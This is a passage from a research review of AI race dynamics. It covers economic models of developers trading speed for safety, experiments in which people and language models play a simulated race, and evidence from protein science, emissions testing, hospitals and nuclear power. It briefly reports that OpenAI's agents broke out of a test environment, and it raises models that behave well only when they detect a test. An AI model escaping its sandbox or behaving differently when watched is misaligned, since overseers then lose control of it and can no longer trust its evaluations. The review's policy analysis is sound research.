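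Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't reward or punish what they see. When developers can respond to each other, the same information lets them detect cheating.

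The extension also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until release. That assumption is too favourable, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July. Outside evaluators would therefore be useful for more than detecting a secret lead.

### Whether greater danger slows a race

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model become more cautious as the danger increases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues instead that firms ignore the size of a catastrophe they would share. It also claims that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten human existence, will not stop the race to AGI. The first developer to succeed would still win everything after such a disaster, so each developer would have the same reason to hurry.

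Models differ on what a firm achieves by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's slowdown immediately lowers the danger, and the rival may slow down too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead takes the rival's acceleration as given. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. It attributes the difference to timing, since firms in that model choose before a race has begun.

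The claim about warning shots follows from the model's assumptions and has not been tested against history. A small disaster would leave the prize unchanged, but it could change what firms believe. If it convinced both firms in the earlier example that the hazard was 12% a year rather than 8%, pacing would become an equilibrium. A small disaster could also lead a government to impose a rule, which the claim doesn't account for. The claim also depends on a follower getting almost nothing. A developer that expected to earn billions in second place would have more to gain from waiting.

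### What it takes to accept a month's delay

Gan calculates how much safety a developer must gain before it will accept another month of delay. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* identical developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time for the safety research that reduces the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all of them.

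Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) from one more month of delay for everyone. One developer's work causes one *N*th of the danger, so if that developer alone arrives a month earlier, the cumulative hazard rises by *V*/*N*.

That month lets the developer collect its payoff sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any rival by *e*^*κ*. When all developers are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a small head start raises that chance by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² per month. If the prize makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, and the developers divide the rest equally, the expected payoff rises by the proportion *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* per month.

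A developer goes on speeding up until the extra danger offsets these two gains, so that

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle for delay:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three developers, Gan uses *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. The first term is then 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

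A common rule for all developers adds delay at a much lower threshold. Gan's version sets the same research share for everyone to maximise the developers' combined payoff. Somebody wins the prize however fast they all go, so the prize doesn't affect the choice of share, and the rule counts the danger to every developer. It adds delay as long as *V* is above *r*, which is 0.25% a month.

Suppose the industry has a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A racing developer would take another month only if it raised that chance to at least about 27.1%. Under the common rule, an increase to about 25.06% would be enough.

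### How much a speed limit could achieve

Gan calculates these outcomes for different numbers of developers and different rules, with safety research at 5% of computing power throughout:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
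| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research at first. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed share of it provides almost 3,000 times as much computation after 69 months. The first 12 months of delay lower the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points and the next 39 months lower it by another 41, so the reduction per month is largest in the first year.

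None of these figures is an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is Gan's assumption. He chose *κ* so that three developers would race at that share. The 8.3% hurdle therefore shows how strong the commercial incentive would have to be to explain the assumed speed.

Developers in a race go faster than they would under the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. The share of the added risk that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts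 for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

The results also weaken if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains on average 44% of the gap. If the probability is below about 12%, no strength of contest can produce the assumed race, because the other force and ordinary impatience already push developers beyond a 50% research share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher than these general estimates because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

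Delay helps in this model only because safety research makes progress during it. Without that progress, slower development would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing developers would not slow down and the common rule would not require them to. The case for a speed limit therefore depends on what developers and others would learn in the extra time.

Gan's common rule serves the developers' interests, so 69 months may not be the best length for society. The calculation leaves out the benefits to customers of having better AI sooner, the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else, and foreign rivals.

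### One developer's restraint and open publication

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. A more moderate cut by one developer achieves a similar proportion of the reduction from a joint cut. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

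In Gan's model, when developers are level and one holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of each firm's value, and speed up if it is small. Gan's inputs are exactly on the boundary between these cases, so slight restraint by one developer doesn't change the others' speed. The helpful response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found therefore depends, in this model, on the relative size of the prize.

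According to Gan, a joint pledge would not hold either. If all three developers promised to use the common research share, an extra month of delay would be worth only 0.25% to them, while each would need 8.3% to forgo a head start. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about voluntary restraint because the firms in their model can retaliate, whereas Gan's developers choose a research share for the whole period and can't react when a rival cheats.

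Complete openness would remove the temptation to race ahead. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also change the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. Each would therefore choose to slow down to the pace set by the common rule without being told to.

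Actual open releases are far from this ideal. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that keeps part of its research private has a reason to hurry with that part. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, which the model doesn't include. Gan treats the result as a benchmark, and his reasoning applies to publishing capability research. Publishing safety tests or reports on computing power would not change the prize for being first.

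### Safety requirements without a speed limit

A government might find it easier to require safety work than to limit speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6% if they race. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the probability would be 4.1%.

The requirement achieves less than its size suggests for two reasons. First, Gan assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Second, developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. A separate calculation isolates this second effect by making safety research 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept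 their speed, but they raise capability research to 61% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Faster racing therefore cancels about a quarter of the gain.

This offset is probably too large. A developer that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on research has none left for customers. In the model this does not lower its payoff, which excludes revenue from current services. Real developers need that revenue, so they could not shift so much computing power into research. Even with the offset, a fall of 21 points would be a large benefit. Gan argues that safety requirements leave the incentive to hurry in place, and he applies this argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed.

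Governments could also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, defined as the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. Safety grows with the computing power used for it, raised to an exponent *a*, and performance grows in the same way with an exponent *b*. Each 1% improvement in performance also lowers safety by about *θ*%, because better-performing systems are harder to keep safe.

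If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(*a* − *θb*). When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 but get 16% worse if *θ* is 1.5, because the added risk from better performance then outweighs the added safety. Expensive computing power makes developers buy less for both purposes, so it should improve the odds when *θ* is 1.5 and worsen them when *θ* is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for two identical developers and found the same pattern, with a higher price making disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *a*/*b*.

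A tax on AI chips could therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how quickly safety gets harder to achieve as models improve. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence about how computing power affects safety than about how it affects performance.

Subsidies can backfire too. A large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power makes disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety, but a small subsidy may increase the danger. Where performance and safety conflict strongly, it is better to help the stronger developer, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them and intensifies the race. Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer, defined as the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, works reliably only if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival. If the difference is slight, the subsidy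 often lowers overall safety.

### Rules that suppress worthwhile risks

The models above are about too little caution, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, looked for conditions in which a safety rule would do harm. In their model, two teams must complete a series of development steps to win a large prize, and earn some income at each step. A team that follows safety precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1. A team that ignores them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has been more successful.

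A race is short if the final prize, spread over the steps needed to win it, is much larger than the income from each step. The income can then be ignored. Suppose that the prize is 100, that unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and that finishing in two thirds of the time makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. The payoffs depend on the probability of a setback:

| Probability of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
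|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 |

At 60%, each team gains by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both were safe. A rule that enforced safety would help them. At 90%, unsafe behaviour reduces a team's payoff so much that teams learn to avoid it, and a rule would change little. At 20%, both teams do better if both ignore the precautions, and a rule that forced them to be safe would leave each 10 worse off.

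The boundaries follow from the same payoffs. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. Safe behaviour spreads when it has the higher payoff against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires a probability above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams won't adopt safe behaviour without a rule. With more than two teams, this middle range grows and the range in which safety spreads without a rule disappears, because one unsafe team can take the prize from the rest.

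In a long race, income from each step matters more than the final prize, and teams can be too cautious. Suppose two teams divide an income of 4 at each step, precautions cost each team 1, and the probability of a setback is 30%. If both teams are safe, each earns 1 per step, but if both are unsafe, each earns 70% of 2, or 1.4 on average. Safe behaviour can still prevail, because many teams start out safe and then copy their rival. A team that abandons its precautions soon faces an equally unsafe rival, so it gains little. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

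Frontier AI has features of both long and short races. Developers already earn billions from each generation of models, as in a long race, but some of them expect the first AGI to be worth far more than anything before it, as in a short one. The advice for regulators is opposite in the two cases, and Han and colleagues stress that a rule chosen without knowing the time scale may do harm.

Their warning about over-regulation doesn't account for harm to outsiders. Welfare in the model is the teams' average payoff, and a setback hurts only the team that caused it or, in a variant, its competitors as well. In the 20% row, ignoring precautions raises the teams' combined payoff from 100 to 120, so an expected harm to outsiders of more than 20 would justify the rule. The warning is strongest for failures that mainly damage the developer, such as an unreliable product, and weakest for an AI system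 that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Regulators in these models also have no interests of their own, and their only limitation is what they can observe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how developers, users and regulators influence one another among the questions researchers still need to model.

### Agreements that developers may refuse

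A regulator that can't tell whether the probability of a setback is 20% or 60% doesn't know whether to enforce precautions. It may find out only after the technology is in wide use, when controlling it is harder. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed letting developers choose whether to commit to precautions. In their model, each of two teams can offer to commit before a race, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. A team that then breaks the agreement is penalized, while a team that refused to commit is free to skip precautions.

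The payoff table shows why this might work. When the probability of a setback is 60%, two committed teams get 50 each. A team that refuses can't exploit a careful rival, because a committed team takes precautions only if the other has also committed. Both teams are then unsafe and get 30, so committing is better. When the probability is 20%, the teams get 60 each if both refuse and 50 each if both commit. Teams therefore choose safety only when it benefits them both, and a regulator doesn't have to measure the risk.

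In simulated populations of teams that could not commit to safety, strong penalties for all unsafe behaviour suppressed risks worth taking, and weak penalties left too much unsafe behaviour at intermediate levels of risk. When teams could commit, unsafe teams that had openly refused to do so dominated at low risk, and safe teams dominated at higher risk. The results were similar whether the other team or an outside institution imposed the penalty.

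The penalty for breaking a safety agreement has to be substantial. In the main simulations, it cut a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. When punishing a cheating team slowed the punisher just as much, some teams promised to be safe and then broke that promise. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as a penalty, and that developers could use legal contracts to enforce the agreements.

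Developers choose whether to make commitments of this kind, but are bound by them afterwards. The findings therefore offer little support for promises that no authority can enforce, which Gan expects developers to break. Binding commitments also don't solve the problem of harm to outsiders. If two developers would both profit from a risk that falls mainly on the public, both will refuse to commit and remain free to take it.

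## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

The formal models assume that developers work out their best response to a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that tested what people do by having pairs of strangers play a simulated AI race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the results.

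### The rules of the race

The game is similar to the model in *To regulate or not*. Two players each run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, they choose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing each other's choice. A safe move advances the company 1 step and an unsafe move advances it 1.5. The players also divide an income of 4 points in proportion to their speed that round, and anyone who chose the safe move loses 1 point. Two safe players therefore get 1 point each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

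The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player with more steps wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, they get 50 points each.

A winner, or each of two tied players, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser never suffers a setback, however many unsafe moves it made.

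Here is a race that ends after five rounds:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points for A and B | Total steps for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 5.5 and 5 |
| 5 | safe | safe | 1 and 1 | 6.5 and 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points including the prize. Three of its five moves were unsafe, so with a maximum risk of 60% it has a 36% chance of losing all its points, and its expected payoff is 69.4. B keeps 6.6. If A had made a safe move in round 4, the two would have tied with 57 points and a 24% risk each, and each would have had an expected payoff of 43.3. The unsafe move in that round raised A's expected payoff by 26 points and lowered B's by almost 37.

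Players who make the same move in every round can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, players do much better if both are always safe, and neither would gain by switching to unsafe moves for the whole race. But a player can exploit a rival that is always safe by making a single unsafe move. In a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move wins the prize with a 12% chance of a setback. The expected payoff is 93.6, compared with 55 for a tie between two safe players. With a maximum risk of 90%, the expected payoff is still 87.2.

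### How people played

From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would make fewer unsafe moves at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

The difference between the 10% group and the others is small, about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be due to the risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality and other personal traits.

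The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that raises the chance of an unsafe move from 50% to 70%. The researchers had also measured players' general attitude to risk beforehand by letting them choose among six gambles, but this did not predict unsafe moves.

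The tendency to respond in kind is fairly well supported, though its size is uncertain. A second analysis accounted for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. It estimated that when a player's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of the player making an unsafe move next by 1.3, down from 1.8 in the comparable first analysis. The result could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

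The evidence that players took more risk when they fell behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and leaders are slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers ran these analyses only after their registered predictions had failed.

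The rules may have encouraged trailing players to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves without expecting a penalty. A trailing AI company can suffer a setback even if it loses the race. However, Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with other kinds of contest in which people also took more risk when they had little chance of winning.

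### What this adds to models of rational players

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either a safe or an unsafe one. When players reliably copy the higher-earning strategies, the model predicts unsafe moves about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%, but real players' unsafe moves did not drop as sharply.

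To make the model match how people played, the researchers had to make copying close to random. In the fitted version, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time. The good fit is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people played and then adjusted the model to match three averages.

The experiment is more informative about retaliation, the threat that can keep both firms pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. People's responses to unsafe moves suggest that they would carry out this threat. But retaliation can also turn one unsafe move into a long exchange of them, and this danger matters more when players make mistakes. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that greater danger alone would slow a race.

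### Language models as players

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three models from Google's Gemini Flash family ranged from 73% to 83%. The figure for people was 56%.

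Several models followed extreme policies. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too. Among the fixed policies in the payoff table, this one earns two identical players the most. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk and was unsafe on 12% to 15% of moves at all three levels. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe on every move at 10% and still on 54% of them at 90%.

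People varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group the players' first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two of them. A model whose average is close to the human one may also choose its moves differently. The rival's last move was the most useful predictor of what people would do, but it was almost no help in predicting the moves of GPT-5.4-nano, the model whose average was closest to theirs.

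Pham and colleagues also added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very daring. Replacing the most cautious description with the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tested this way. A company that let an AI agent make such decisions might therefore get cautious or reckless ones depending on how it worded the instructions.

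Only the two small OpenAI models played in races of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. This is weak evidence against the theoretical prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous. Adding companies also changed the income from each move and the length of the prompt, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

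In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt included a daring executive, the order reversed, with unsafe moves 50% of the time for companies in last place and 63% for leaders. Pham and colleagues think this is because unsafe moves had put those companies in the lead. The same problem affects the human data, since a player's position depends partly on earlier choices.

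It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In tests by Pham and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models above, some of which are far more capable.

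### Role-playing governments and companies

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Typically, 8 to 12 people form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide what research to pursue, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

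The company teams usually stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. Some tried to get governments to share the cost of safety work. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, for example by hacking its research. A trailing player in the online experiment could only take risks with its own technology, so that experiment may miss the most dangerous response to falling behind.

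Games tended to end better when governments coordinated or when the players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI. But these endings depended on the facilitator's rulings, so they are not evidence that a pause would work. The designers also wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Their account is useful for finding moves that a simpler model leaves out, such as theft and sabotage, but not for estimating how likely those moves are.

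### From players to companies

Apparently no published experiment has compared AI races with and without a regulator, a fine or a binding agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability, commitments and a coordinated slowdown as subjects for later work. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues predict that developers would choose binding commitments when these help both sides, but nobody seems to have tested this on people. Researchers could do so with a small change to the existing game, by letting both players decide before the first round whether to sign an agreement under which anyone who makes an unsafe move forfeits the prize.

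Every player in the online experiment had a rival, and nobody has run the game without one, so nobody knows how many of the unsafe moves were due to competition. Some players may simply have wanted the higher income that an unsafe move brings in every round.

The stakes were small. In the worked race, A's unsafe move in round 4 was worth about 52 pence. People may gamble with such a sum, or copy a stranger out of irritation, but think harder about a billion dollars. Companies also have boards, lawyers and months to decide, whereas the players had two minutes per move. More deliberation might make the results less noisy, but it wouldn't necessarily make companies safer, because a player who calculates carefully will notice how much a single unsafe move can earn against a rival that is always safe.

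The wording could have influenced players in either direction. The instructions never mentioned AI, but they labelled the moves SAFE and UNSAFE, which may have made some people reluctant to choose the second. Talk of a race for supremacy may have encouraged others to try to win regardless of the consequences.

The game differs most from frontier AI development in that an unsafe move could hurt only the player who made it, apart from the prize and income it took from the rival. The experiment therefore did not test how people weigh a lead against harm to the public. It gives some reason to expect that a developer will cut safety after seeing a rival do so, since people did this even when the risk was entirely their own.

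## Evidence from other industries on competition, regulation and safety

Businesses in other industries have competed for much larger stakes than the few pounds people risked in the online AI race, and economists have measured what happened to the quality of their work. Comparing businesses that have many rivals with those that have few would mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, a hospital with ten others nearby is usually in a big city and treats different patients from a rural one. The most useful studies use a comparison group that is similar in these other ways but faces less competitive pressure, or follow the same businesses through a change in the law.

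### Faster and worse protein structures

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive where scientists deposit the three-dimensional protein structures they work out. It scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Most of the credit for a structure goes to the team that publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the scores to measure how competing to publish first affects the quality of the structures.

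Researchers predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using facts known before the work began, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely than those near the bottom to have several teams working on them at once. Teams also finished the structures of top-ranked proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

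Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide range of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about being first. The study's estimates imply these changes between a protein near the bottom of the ranking and one near the top:

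| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months less |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 lower |

If difficulty were the only cause, quality would have fallen equally in both groups. The last column is therefore an estimate of the effect of competition. It is probably an underestimate, because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

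A survey experiment supports this interpretation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told each one either that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing or that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The effect on quality was much smaller. Scientists with a rival planned 3.4% fewer checks overall, and 5% to 10% fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

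The scientists hurried even though finishing second still earns substantial credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations, so the winner gets about 56% of the citations and the loser 44%. A similar split ended the race in Choi and colleagues' example, but those firms had to pay for the damage an unsafe product did, while a scientist loses little by publishing an imprecise structure. A modest first-mover advantage can lead people to cut corners if others bear most of the harm.

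### Emissions tests with rivals nearby

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't lower the price to attract customers, but they can pass cars that should fail. A garage earns far more from a customer's future repairs than from the test, and failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

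Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. They found that, after accounting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars fail, this reduced failures by slightly more than 1%. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

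The number of rivals near each garage was not random, so the researchers looked at cases in which competition should not affect pass rates. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a police department or an electricity company. Their pass rates were no higher when other garages were nearby. Rivals also had no effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

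The effect of competition depended most on the age of the car. Competition raised the pass rate of cars built from 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer ones, although the same garages tested both. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before some of the computer's checks are ready again. The rules allow two unready checks in the older cars and only one in the newer cars, which makes faults harder to hide in the newer ones. Making a safety test harder to fake may therefore protect it without reducing the number of competitors.

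Garages that had opened within the past year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few loyal customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. This fits the concern that AI developers struggling to survive will take more risks, although new garages without nearby rivals were stricter than average.

### Hospitals and nuclear plants that became safer

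Competition had the opposite effect in England's National Health Service. Before 2006, family doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital, so hospitals had little need to attract patients, even in London, where many were close together. That year, the government told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. The health service also paid hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis and let them keep any surplus.

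Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many competitors nearby with those that had few, before and after the reforms. Hospitals with few competitors nearby served as the comparison group because the reforms gave their patients little new choice, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Survival 30 days after a heart attack became 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Spending did not rise detectably more at the hospitals facing the most competition. The researchers valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

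Not all studies of these reforms agree, but heart attack deaths are a good test of their effects. Mordoh (2011) notes that these deaths are fairly common, easy to measure and hard to hide, and that hospitals are less able to turn away the sickest patients in an emergency.

American nuclear power is a second case. From the late 1990s, owners sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which charged market prices for electricity rather than regulated ones. In a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Bier, Joosten and colleagues warned that the restructuring could affect safety because a company trying to cut costs might neglect maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which also generated more electricity.

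The sales ended price regulation but left safety regulation in place, so they are no evidence that a nuclear company would be safe without it. The American result may also not hold in other countries. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) examined the reliability of nuclear plants worldwide, which is only one part of safety, and found that the effects of similar reforms varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

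### Whether buyers can observe safety

England first tried hospital competition in the 1990s, when hospitals could negotiate prices. Propper and her co-authors found that hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had no published death rates. Hospitals in competitive areas shortened waiting times, while the quality that buyers could not see got worse. After 2006, prices were fixed, and patients moved towards hospitals with better survival rates and fewer infections.

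Frontier AI resembles both periods. Customers quickly notice when an AI agent deletes their files or ignores instructions, so developers have good reason to compete on that kind of safety. The argument that customers will reward safe AI is most plausible here. But customers can't easily see whether a model would help a determined attacker, or whether it behaves well only when it detects a test. Nobody fixes the price of AI models either. A developer can save on hidden safety work and spend the money on a lower price or a better benchmark score, both of which customers can see.

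Publishing test results might move AI towards the conditions of the later period, but it would help only if the results measured the danger as directly as a death rate measures bad care. If buyers judged developers by an easily manipulated score, competition could improve the score without improving safety.

### Who bears the harm

Patients have a reason to choose safe hospitals because they suffer if they choose a bad one. Drivers can save money by choosing a garage that is lenient on emissions tests, while other people breathe the exhaust. Self-interested choices therefore reward safety in hospitals but not in emissions testing. Bennett and colleagues describe a false pass as a form of quality because the customer wants it, even though it is illegal and harms the public.

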